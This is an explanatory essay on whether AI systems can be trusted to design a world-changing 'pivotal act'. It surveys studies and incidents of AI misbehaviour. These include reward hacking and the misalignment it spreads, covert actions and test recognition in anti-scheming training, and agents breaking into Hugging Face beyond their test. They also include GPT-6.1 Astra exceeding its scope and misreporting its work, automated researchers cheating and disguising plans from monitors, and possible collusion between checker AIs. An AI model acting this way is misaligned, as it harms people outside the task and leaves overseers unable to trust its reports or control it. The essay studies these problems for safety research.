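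The instruction has to be there when the model acts. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added it afterwards to records of earlier cheating and trained a model on those records, the misbehaviour still spread, especially in agent tasks. Dubiński and colleagues found that the original instruction can set off the bad behaviour in inoculated models, and in some experiments instructions that said the opposite did too.

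Attempts to repeat the Anthropic study have given mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, an openly available model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions tended to fail. The model learned to cheat almost every time and became more misaligned, but the added instruction prevented that misalignment. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from the instruction in the models they tried. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. They saw no broadly malicious behavior, but they did see more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

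Jose and Stastny also tried to protect a model in advance. They had it read about 56,000 invented documents, many resembling magazine articles, that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. By every measure of belief they used, the model accepted this view. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debate and approved of its own cheating. But when they then trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never read the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents.

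The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad character that they were meant to break. Whatever the reason, the model's stated beliefs didn't predict how later training would change it. This matters for a plan to check an AI's values and then train it further to be a better scientist.

### Does good conduct spread as well?

The repair with health advice was a small example of good conduct spreading from one subject to others. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI systems, ran the largest test of this kind and published it in September 2025 as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*.

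Deliberative alignment teaches a model a set of written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. In one experiment, the principles ruled out covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers tested the trained models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 settings, chosen to be far from the training examples. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards.

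The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold on unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence that trained restraint can carry over to situations outside training. The researchers also gave a model a hidden goal before this training. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, though they could still provoke misbehaviour with more thorough testing. However, the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and such remarks made covert actions less likely, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

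Even a rate of 0.4% could be too high for a long project. If an AI had 1,000 independent opportunities like the ones in these tests, the chance of at least one covert action would be

1 − 0.996^1000 ≈ 98%

Real work would contain fewer temptations than tests built to provoke misconduct, and most covert actions would do little harm. But relying on the AI's restraint would require a much lower rate of covert actions, or people who could catch the ones that occurred.

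Later work on teaching principles, including several 2026 studies that Jose and Stastny describe, has produced less striking results. To try to prevent the misalignment that comes from training a model only to be helpful, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on conversations that followed a constitution, a written account of the character and principles the model should have. Adding invented documents to this training brought no improvement, and models trained on them misbehaved more in response to triggers. Korbak and colleagues found that the benefits of reading about well-behaved AI often didn't survive further training.

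Li and colleagues had more success using documents to connect traits that a model didn't already associate with each other. Jose and Stastny got the same result with an invented link between reward hacking and certain ethical opinions. After they trained the model to reward hack, it expressed those opinions. It seems fairly easy to add a new connection and much harder to undo one that appears throughout the model's training data.

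This is both encouraging and worrying for anyone who wants an AI with good values in a new science. A model has read a great deal about honest people, so learning to be honest in one subject should make it more likely to be honest in the next. But a pivotal act is an unusual thing to ask of an honest character. In stories about AIs that secretly build machines to change the world, the AIs are mostly not honest, so the assignment itself might make the model act more like a dishonest character, though nobody has tested this.

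### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

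METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. That is still a bad reason for breaking into a company, but it makes the agents' values harder to judge.

The attack itself fits two explanations. Training may have taught the agents to care more about the score than about other people's property, as years of rewards for high scores could easily do. Or they may have had acceptable values but misjudged where the exercise ended. Their assignment was to break into computers, so an agent might reasonably have supposed that anything it could reach was part of the test.

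As in CoinRun, if agents were allowed to touch everything they could reach in training, "stay within what is authorised" and "use whatever raises the score" earned the same rewards. To find out which rule the agents had learned, researchers would have to put similar agents in a sealed copy of the situation, tell them clearly that the company was off limits, and see whether they stopped. An agent that stopped at once had probably misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but one that carried on or took more care to hide had not.

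The two explanations also call for different remedies, since clearer instructions would correct a misunderstanding but would do little for an agent that didn't care about them. The explanations can overlap, though. A careful human tester who was unsure whether a company had agreed to an attack would ask first, so an agent that doesn't ask may have a fault in its values even if it sincerely misunderstood what it was allowed to attack.

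Soon afterwards, OpenAI again had trouble keeping a model within its boundaries. In September 2026 it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI's testing found the fault before release, but this was a leading company's newest model, and staying within an assignment is among the simplest things one could ask of an AI with access to a laboratory.

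### New subjects, more ability and higher stakes

A pivotal act would require an AI to work on a new subject, with greater ability and higher stakes than in its training. Most of these experiments test the first of these changes, a new subject or at least a new kind of situation. Bad conduct spread from code to marital advice, and good conduct spread from health advice to everything else in the test. Trained values can therefore carry over to very different subjects, but whether good or bad conduct spreads depends on what the training suggested about the model's character. Researchers can keep measuring this with few resources.

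There is much less evidence about what happens to values as ability rises. The tree-chopping agent is the clearest case, because its goal went wrong as a result of its becoming more skilled, but it lived in a tiny simulated forest. Schreiber and Goldstein compared small models with large ones, and each model got its bad training at its own size, so they didn't test one model as it became more able. A closer test would give a model good values, greatly increase its ability through training unrelated to conduct, and then check whether the values had held. Jose and Stastny's study roughly followed this order, but its later training taught cheating.

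Researchers have tested how trained values carry over to higher stakes the least. Their high-stakes scenarios are fictional, so nobody is harmed if the model misbehaves. In one that Jose and Stastny used, a model can blackmail somebody to stop a new monitoring system. In another, it can frame a colleague to gain more influence. The attack on Hugging Face had real consequences, but it was an accident, with no control group and no agreement about what the agents thought they were doing. More experiments of the present kind won't fill this gap, because an experimenter can't ethically give an AI a real chance to do enormous harm just to see what it does.

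## Could weaker AI do the research while people check it?

Nobody can safely test a very capable AI's values with real stakes, so its makers might look for a plan that depends less on its good behaviour. They could use an AI too limited to be dangerous, provided somebody finds a weak pivotal act for it to carry out or design. Or they could use a more capable AI and accept only work that people can check.

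An AI that only proves theorems might satisfy both conditions. It could do this without any knowledge of people or laboratories, and a simple program could check every proof.

### An AI that only proves theorems

In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested training a theorem prover through a contest in which one program sets theorems and another tries to prove them. He thought the prover might become far better than any human at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world.

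Yudkowsky partly agreed. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. He thought people in that world would have a plausible way to survive, because a shallow system that practised against itself might find the proof. Yudkowsky was more worried about the kind of AI Ngo had in mind, which would understand mathematics more deeply than people do. He thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was less sure about one at Einstein's level.

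In a machine-readable proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A checking program rejects the proof if any line breaks the rules, and the program can be short enough for people to examine closely. Much of the optimism in *Provably safe systems* (2023) rests on this, since people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. They don't have to read the proof, and if the checker reports only "valid" or "invalid", the AI has very little opportunity to influence anybody.

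In *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Yudkowsky arrives at such a prover through an imaginary conversation. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual set of axioms for mathematics.) Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety will be limited by how well its makers can give it the stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else. Alice says that this must still be safer, and Bob asks how much safer.

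AI can now produce many machine-checked proofs, as some of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts show, so a shortage of proofs is no longer the main obstacle. But nobody has identified a theorem whose proof would save the world. Many of today's strongest systems also lack one of the imagined prover's safety features, because they are language models that have read a vast amount about people. A proof checker therefore protects their users from false proofs but not from anything else the models might do.

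### What a proof checker can't check

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that the output is always in ascending order. The AI supplies a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the proof is valid and the proof checker accepts it. The company forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

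That is easy to fix, because everybody knows what sorting is. Suppose the warehouse robot comes with a proof that it never exceeds walking pace while its sensor reports a person within two metres. The proof covers only cases where the sensor reports the person, so if it misses somebody crouching behind a parcel, the robot may hit them at full speed without contradicting the proof. A proof that a molecular machine is safe would need a mathematical description of harm and of everything in the world that the machine could affect, and nobody knows how to write either.

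*Provably safe systems* predicts that proofs of safety will become more routine as AI gets better at proving theorems and working out what happens inside neural networks. Better theorem provers would find proofs faster, but people would still have to choose the right thing to prove.

*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a LessWrong post, tries to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help with alignment at all. A reader objected that it assumed people could state the questions formally, when formalising some of them might require a strongly superhuman AI. The post's author estimated that only two or three of the uses were practical with systems likely to exist in time, but pointed out that this was more than none.

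The best candidates for proof are probably statements about software. For example, people can say exactly what it means for a program never to let an outside message overwrite its instructions. Proofs of such statements could contribute to the more secure internet in Critch's pivotal process, though they wouldn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

### Other limited AIs

Yudkowsky was willing to consider other limited AIs on the same terms. One would study data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run. He thought this AI would be more dangerous than a prover, because it would have to form hypotheses about the real world. But it might be less dangerous than an AI that plans experiments, because its choices wouldn't affect what it observed. Another would rely entirely on extraordinary pattern recognition. He told Ngo that if there were a pivotal act such an AI could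 do, it would immediately become the main thing to work on, but he knew of none.

His colleague Soares also doubts that people could carry out a pivotal act by combining many narrow AI services. He attributes this plan to the engineer Eric Drexler but warns that he may be misrepresenting it. Soares thinks that either the services will be too narrow to matter or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expects somebody else's general AI to end the world before the plan is finished.

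The search for a weak pivotal act has been unsuccessful so far, but that doesn't prove that none exists. Limited AIs can also do much more now than in 2021. But the same progress helps the projects that the act would have to stop, so it doesn't necessarily make a weak pivotal act more feasible.

### Alignment research first

Ngo proposed having AI advance alignment research faster than people can. He expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world and doing this kind of research before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. Solving intellectual problems also seemed less dangerous to him than trying to bring about particular outcomes.

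Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its makers call the task. He thought the danger came from making a powerful mind think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find. He considered alignment research worse in this respect than nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. An AI that designs molecular machines could in principle know nothing about either subject. He also argued that an AI people could trust to build an aligned AI would already have to be aligned. There might also be little time for the research, since he guessed that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that could destroy the world if somebody scaled it up.

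In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano disputes the order of events. He expects AIs to suggest ideas, recognise problems with them and propose changes, at least in small ways, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He grants that this doesn't solve the problem, because AIs may fail to solve alignment just as people have. He also doesn't think any single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AIs could also reduce the danger by demonstrating it convincingly, and by using up resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively.

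Part of Yudkowsky's objection is out of date. AI companies already use their models to write AI code every day, mostly to make better products. Refusing to use these models for alignment research wouldn't make them any less familiar with how AI works. The chicken-and-egg problem remains unless people can check the research without trusting the AI that produced it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that "we have a real shot" but there are many ways to fail. In a talk at Anthropic the same year, he called safe automation basically the key question for solving alignment. His intermediate goal is an AI that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He would begin with empirical research, such as experiments on existing models, because people can judge the results more easily. That work could then help with conceptual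 questions, where there may be no experiment to settle a disagreement.

One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubted that alignment research could keep up with capability research, because a company can measure capability by its revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. Failed attempts to make an AI more capable also leave time to try again. The reader concluded that capability research might be inherently easier to automate, however hard people worked on alignment. In the 2026 talk *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities more than alignment, and that human oversight will break down at scale.

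Suppose AI makes capability research ten times faster and alignment research three times faster. A company would then get ten years' worth of new capabilities in a year, with only three years' worth of alignment research to make them safe. It would be in a worse position than before despite having more alignment research, unless it slowed its capability research.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

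Christiano argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. A car maker may not know how to invent a battery that holds twice as much energy. But if somebody hands it one, an engineer can charge the battery, drain it and measure the energy within a day.

Checking work is usually easier than doing it, but there are exceptions. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A customer can get round this by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they stop. Reviewers of an AI's work could similarly reject any design they can't follow, but they would lose some good designs, possibly including the only one that would have worked.

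The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks much of his disagreement with Christiano stems from this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, which is a somewhat stronger claim than that checking them is easier than finding them. A commenter complained that Wentworth was attacking a claim nobody had made. Wentworth replied that he doesn't need most properties to be hard to check. If people's survival depends on even one property they can't check, they can't safely leave the system's alignment to somebody else. The car maker can measure the battery's energy in a day, but learning whether the battery will catch fire in its eighth year is much harder.

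Both of them can be right. Suppose people would need 500 years to invent a machine and 25 years to check an AI's design for it. Checking would be 20 times faster than inventing, but still too slow if a competitor was going to release a dangerous AI in five years.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that an AGI can't produce anything people could check and then safely use to save the world. If people can't already perform the act, he argues, the AI's plan must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century with the complete design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't work out from the design why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws nobody had discovered yet.

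Christiano calls this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. The AI could explain the physics along with the design, and people can often follow and test a discovery they could never have made. The thirteenth-century owner could also test the machine by switching it on and feeling the air.

Feeling the air wouldn't reveal every effect, though. Around 1930, engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because they didn't burn and weren't poisonous. Chemists didn't work out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. The engineers had tested for the dangers they knew about, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An AI that wanted to cause harm could choose a design with a fault where its reviewers were unlikely to look.

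How much people can check also depends on what they ask the AI to produce.

| Product | What people can check before use | What they can't check | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Every step, with a short program | Whether the theorem covers everything they need | A false step fails at once; a badly chosen theorem passes, and the trouble appears later in whatever relies on it |
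| Repeatable experiment | The code and data, and whether other teams get the same result | Whether the result holds in conditions that nobody has tried | A repeat gives a different answer, unless every team shares the same mistaken assumption |
| Design for a novel physical device | The calculations, the separate parts and perhaps a small prototype | How the finished device behaves at full scale and over many years | The device fails in a trial or in use, when the damage may be permanent |
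| Political strategy | The facts, the law and the historical precedents | How governments and rivals will react | Events go badly, and people disagree about whether the strategy was to blame |

A pivotal act would probably need more than one of these products, but the people planning it could still choose an act partly by how much of it they could check. For example, Ngo's idea of alarming decision-makers with evidence of the danger relies largely on experiments that rival laboratories and foreign governments could repeat themselves. The governments' response would still be uncertain.

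### Ten failures with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested automated alignment research on problems that people already know how to measure. They chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery, power seeking, reward hacking and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each, they picked a small, openly available model and three to five benchmarks.

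Five AI researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They posted their results on a shared forum and leaderboard, then tried again. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or training on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

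The score for each benchmark was

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on an honesty test has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. If a method closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on the other, the ordinary average is 34% but the geometric mean is 16%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the rest.

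The AI researchers made progress on all ten failures. For all ten, their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the researchers had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced misbehaviour in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI stages conversations to provoke another into behaving badly.

For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea scored above zero without reducing the model's general abilities too much.

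The contest was very uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI researchers could keep improving theirs. The AI's figure is also the best of about 150 attempts. If luck typically moves a score by 3 points in either direction, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 8 points better than it was, and the best of four only about 3 points better. But the AI researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Giving the AI researchers a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

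In another test, a slightly weaker AI, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, its best attempt, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the result doesn't show that the model it trained was as well aligned in general as the released one.

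These results support Christiano's expectation that AI can help with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. They also suggest why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did so badly on open-ended research. Those agents had to judge for themselves which ideas deserved more work, whereas the agents here could mostly rely on leaderboard scores.

A leaderboard can only track failures that someone has measured. Chen and colleagues found that when the AI worked on just one benchmark, its methods didn't generalise well, so success on the hidden benchmarks seems to have depended on having several different measurements of the same failure. A new kind of failure may have no measurements at all. Some failures may be too rare to show up in tests, and others may appear only when an AI works for days. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement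 learning on other tasks, which an AI would probably need before it could design a pivotal act.

### Research that nobody can score

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of AI helps people decide whether the next is safe. They argue that the plan could persuade everybody that a dangerous AI was safe, even if the AIs aren't secretly trying to sabotage the research.

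Some tasks, such as writing code for an experiment, have clear answers. Others, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, have no agreed standard, but people still judge them well. The dangerous tasks have no agreed standard, and people tend to judge them badly. One example is using an AI's results on an honesty test to decide whether a much more capable AI is honest, because nobody can safely check the answer by experiment.

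People have misjudged evidence in every science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. They had decades to correct the mistake, but somebody who wrongly declares a dangerous AI safe may not get the chance to correct theirs.

Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's research mistakes to be harder to spot than a person's, partly because of how companies train the AI. Suppose an AI's papers contain 90 obvious mistakes and 10 subtle ones. If its training rewards papers that reviewers approve, it will learn to avoid the obvious mistakes but may keep making the subtle ones. If it does, the papers will have far fewer mistakes, but reviewers will miss nearly all that remain, and they may become less careful because the work looks so good. AIs may also make mistakes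 that a person would be very unlikely to make. In one of the paper's examples, an AI names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test what the test is for.

Even if every paper is sound, people can combine the papers wrongly. Suppose researchers start at even odds on whether a new AI is secretly pursuing its own aims, and ten papers each make it three times less likely. If the papers are independent, the odds against become 3^10 to 1, or about 59,000 to 1. But perhaps all ten assume that a model's behaviour comes from the characters it learned to imitate during training. If there is still a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong, and the papers prove nothing without it, the risk is about

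10% × 50% = 5%

That is one chance in 20, and no amount of checking the papers one by one would reveal it.

### Using AI to check AI

People who can't check an AI's work could get help from other AIs. In a debate, one AI defends a piece of work, another criticizes it, and a person decides which is right. If a safety argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, the critic only has to point to that step. If the defender insists the step is correct, it has to break the step into smaller ones, and the critic points to the faulty one. The person may end up judging a single small claim instead of reading the whole argument.

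This would work well for a proof, where one false step makes the argument fail. Bowkis and colleagues think it is unclear whether debate or similar methods would work for alignment research. Some of the smaller claims would still be judgement calls on which experts disagree, such as how much we can learn about a normal model from an experiment on a deliberately corrupted one. The methods also have no good way to combine uncertain claims that depend on one another. In the example of the ten papers, the defender could win a separate debate about each paper without the human judge learning that all ten share an assumption. Breaking up the work still helps if the smaller questions are easier to judge than the original, but it is unclear how far that is true of alignment research.

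Another proposal is to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including whether it is thinking about deceiving anyone. Soares objects that the second system could stop understanding the first at just the wrong time. He compares this to scanning the brains of a species as it evolves. The scans might make sense for a very long time, then become useless once the species invented language and abstract mathematics. A second system that could keep up would also need to be very capable, and people would need a reason to trust it.

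Chen and colleagues used AI checkers throughout their study. Before each training run, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for forbidden data in the code, and another monitor compared the code with the AI researcher's written description of its method. Other monitors later searched the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating and found it in 39. In 26 of them, the AI researcher had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported as its best.

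AI checkers caught other AIs trying to fool them, which is encouraging, but nobody knows how many cases they missed. Chen and colleagues say that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The same model that did the research also did most of the checking, so researcher and checker may have had the same blind spots. Yudkowsky has a more distant worry, that two very advanced AIs could predict each other's actions and strike a bargain. The checker would approve a dangerous design in return for a share of the designer's gains.

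Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how much the checkers miss. One team would have an AI hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. If the second team found 90 of 100 planted mistakes, the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues detected would suggest a true total of about 43. If it found only 30, the estimate would be about 130. This method assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones. This is harder to ensure when the AI doing the research is cleverer than whoever plants them.

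## What evidence would justify trusting an AI with the design?

Before letting an AI design the brain scanner in Arbital's example, a company would need good evidence that the AI can do the work and that it is aiming at the scanner its makers want, not at a substitute that happened to earn the same rewards in training. The company would also need good evidence that both of these will stay true once the AI has a real laboratory, a science to invent and an opportunity to do great harm. If the company is 95% sure of each of these three claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 15%.

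Yudkowsky's task, which Soares calls the strawberry problem, would test both an AI's ability and whether people can direct it. The AI has to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cells, though not necessarily the molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell takes extraordinary ability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards suggests that it accepts limits. An AI that passed would have earned a good deal of trust. But an AI that can build living tissue could probably also build a plague, so the test is nearly as dangerous as a pivotal act. The company needs evidence it can collect more safely, and then has to work out how much of that evidence still applies to designing a pivotal act.

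### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an AI fails in a fraction p of trials. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is

(1 − p)^n

The 3/n rule gives the failure rate p at which n clean trials in a row would be only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 3,000 clean trials, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

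Even a failure rate of 0.1% would be risky over a long project. If the project involved 1,000 decisions, each about as risky as one trial, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of one in 100,000, and showing that the AI had reached that rate would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The rule also covers only trials of the same kind, and those trials must be independent. An AI that handles one wording of a question well will probably handle the others too, so 3,000 rewordings may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

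### When the conditions change

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that still holds when conditions change. It applies to classifiers, which sort cases into two groups, such as spam and ordinary email. A classifier learns in a source domain, for example the email of existing users, and then works in a target domain, for example the email of a new user. For any rule that the classifier might learn,

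target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error and the target error are the shares of cases that the rule gets wrong in each domain. The divergence depends on how often two rules that the classifier might have learned disagree with each other. It is twice the largest difference between the source and target disagreement rates for any pair of rules. λ is the sum of the source and target error rates for the rule that makes this sum smallest. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both domains, so training in the source can't be expected to teach a rule that works in the target.

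Suppose the warehouse robot has a classifier that looks at each doorway and decides whether to deliver there. It could have learned "the loading bay" or "the yellow door", which always agreed in training, so it made no mistakes. The next building has 20 doorways, including a loading bay with a grey door and a broom cupboard with a yellow one. The two rules disagree about those two doorways, or 10% of the total, so half the divergence is 10%. The loading-bay rule is right in both buildings, so λ is zero, and

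target error ≤ 0% + 10% + 0% = 10%

A robot that had learned the yellow-door rule would hit this limit exactly. It would classify 90% of the doorways correctly but put every parcel in the broom cupboard. The bound limits an average, and an AI can do very well on average and still get the one decision that matters wrong.

To calculate the bound, the engineers also need information about the new building. They can estimate the divergence from pictures of its doorways, without knowing where the parcels should go. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The more easily it can do so, the further apart the domains are. Using a sample of pictures adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the sample grows. But λ also depends on where the parcels in the new building should go.

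The makers of an AI for a pivotal act could measure only the source error beforehand. They have no sample of the situations the AI will meet, partly because its own discoveries will create many of them, and they don't know the right answers. A large network is also flexible enough to learn rules that agree in every test and disagree everywhere else. Half the divergence could then be 100%, which makes the bound useless. The AI might still succeed, but its test results can't guarantee that without some further reason to think that training favours the right rule.

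Ben-David and colleagues also studied classifiers that learn from a mixture of source and target cases. If 80% of the weight in training goes to target cases, the allowance for the difference between the domains shrinks to a fifth of its size. But a classifier that relies on only a few target cases may learn quirks specific to those cases. Even so, a few trials in nearly real conditions can be more useful than many in a simulator.

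### Two AIs with the same record

Suppose the company thinks training is equally likely to have produced the intended goal or a faulty substitute, like the habit of running to the wall in CoinRun. By Bayes's rule, each test the AI passes multiplies the odds that it has the intended goal by the chance that an AI with that goal would pass, divided by the chance that an AI with the substitute would.

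If a trustworthy AI and a faulty one would both be certain to pass a test, passing it doesn't change the odds that the AI is faulty. If the company started with a 50% chance of owning a faulty AI, the chance would still be 50% after the AI passed a million such tests.

Suppose the company finds tests that a sound AI always passes and a faulty one passes half the time. Each independent pass doubles the odds that the AI is sound. If the odds start even, ten passes raise them to 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the AI is faulty falls from 50% to about 0.1%. Even a million tests would not change the odds if a faulty AI were as likely to pass them as a sound one.

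But if the faulty AI can recognise the tests and behaves well during them, it will pass all ten. The ratio for each test is then 1, so passing them leaves the odds at even.

The company probably won't know whether a faulty AI would recognise its tests. Suppose it puts the chance at 10%. A faulty AI would then pass all ten tests about 10% of the time, almost always because it recognised them, and the probability that the company's AI is faulty would be about 9%. Thousands more tests of the same kind would hardly lower that probability, so the company should focus on making tests harder to recognise. Models recognise some tests today, as they did in the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiments. OpenAI wants developers to track this and set blocking thresholds, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

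An AI that can tell tests from real work does the same thing as the second classifier that Ben-David and colleagues describe. Its success would show that tests and real work differ, even if nobody on the staff could see how.

### Evidence that could separate them

The company could keep a whole subject, such as enzyme chemistry, out of the AI's training and then set it problems in that subject. Suppose the AI has learned elsewhere to ask before ordering anything dangerous. If it masters the chemistry and still asks, the company should trust it more, because both ability and restraint have carried over. If it masters the chemistry but stops asking, the company should trust it much less, since this is the combination Soares predicts. If it doesn't master the chemistry, the company learns little about its values.

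Each withheld subject counts as one trial, however many problems it contains. If the AI showed restraint in all ten subjects tested, it could still fail in up to 26% of subjects, at 95% confidence. Withholding a subject from a language model is also difficult, because the training text usually includes something about everything. To withhold enzymes, for example, the developers would have to remove every mention of them from the original training text, including passing mentions in cookery books and court cases. Doing this with a smaller model would cost less, but the developers would then have to argue that the larger one behaves the same way.

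Before each increase in ability, the developers could also publish predictions of how the next model will behave, which would make it harder to explain away the results. Suppose one team gives a 95% chance that the model will accept correction in a new subject, and a rival team gives 40%. If the model accepts correction, the odds shift by a factor of about 2.4 towards the first team's theory. If it refuses, they shift by a factor of 12 towards the rival's.

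A run of accurate predictions should raise trust, especially if the team also predicted failures. Surprises should lower trust, even when they are pleasant, because they show that the team doesn't understand what its training does. A newer model, for example, may behave worse than the one before it. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. A team that had predicted this from the training data would have shown a better grasp of the problem than one that discovered it in testing.

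Another approach is to gradually lengthen the tasks and raise the stakes. OpenAI did something like this in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's plan to run smaller training first and to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". If misconduct stays rare as tasks grow from a day to a week to a month, that is a reason to continue. Misconduct that became more common when the AI had more to gain from it would be a bad sign, because a merely careless AI would have no reason to respond to how much it could gain.

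Evidence gets scarcer as the tasks get more serious. An AI can do 3,000 one-minute tasks in about two days, but 3,000 one-month tasks would take 250 years. A thousand copies could finish them in three months if the company had a thousand laboratories and enough people to judge the results. Even one failure might be unacceptable on tasks that could do enormous harm.

All of these methods rely on behaviour, and a faulty AI could imitate good behaviour. Interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, might distinguish two AIs that behave identically. Nanda and colleagues found the procedure their small network used to add. In an AI that designs molecular machines, researchers would want to find the part that ranks plans, use it to predict what the AI will do in a new situation, and check that altering it changes the AI's choices as predicted. Success would be a strong reason for trust,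 but an innocent explanation of part of the planning would give little reason for trust if most of it remained unexplained.

Researchers could also look for activity inside the network associated with recognizing a test, and weaken it. If the AI still behaved well, its conduct probably didn't depend on believing that somebody was watching. If it began to misbehave, the company should discount every test it had passed.

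An imperfect search can still help. Suppose it finds the hidden goal in 80% of faulty AIs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. A clean result is then 4.5 times as likely from a sound AI (90% against 20%), so it would lower the 9% risk in the earlier example to about 2%, which more of the old tests could not do. But researchers would need faulty AIs to check whether the search catches 80% of them. They can build some on purpose, as they did with models trained on insecure code, but a fault that arises by accident in a much more capable AI may be harder to find.

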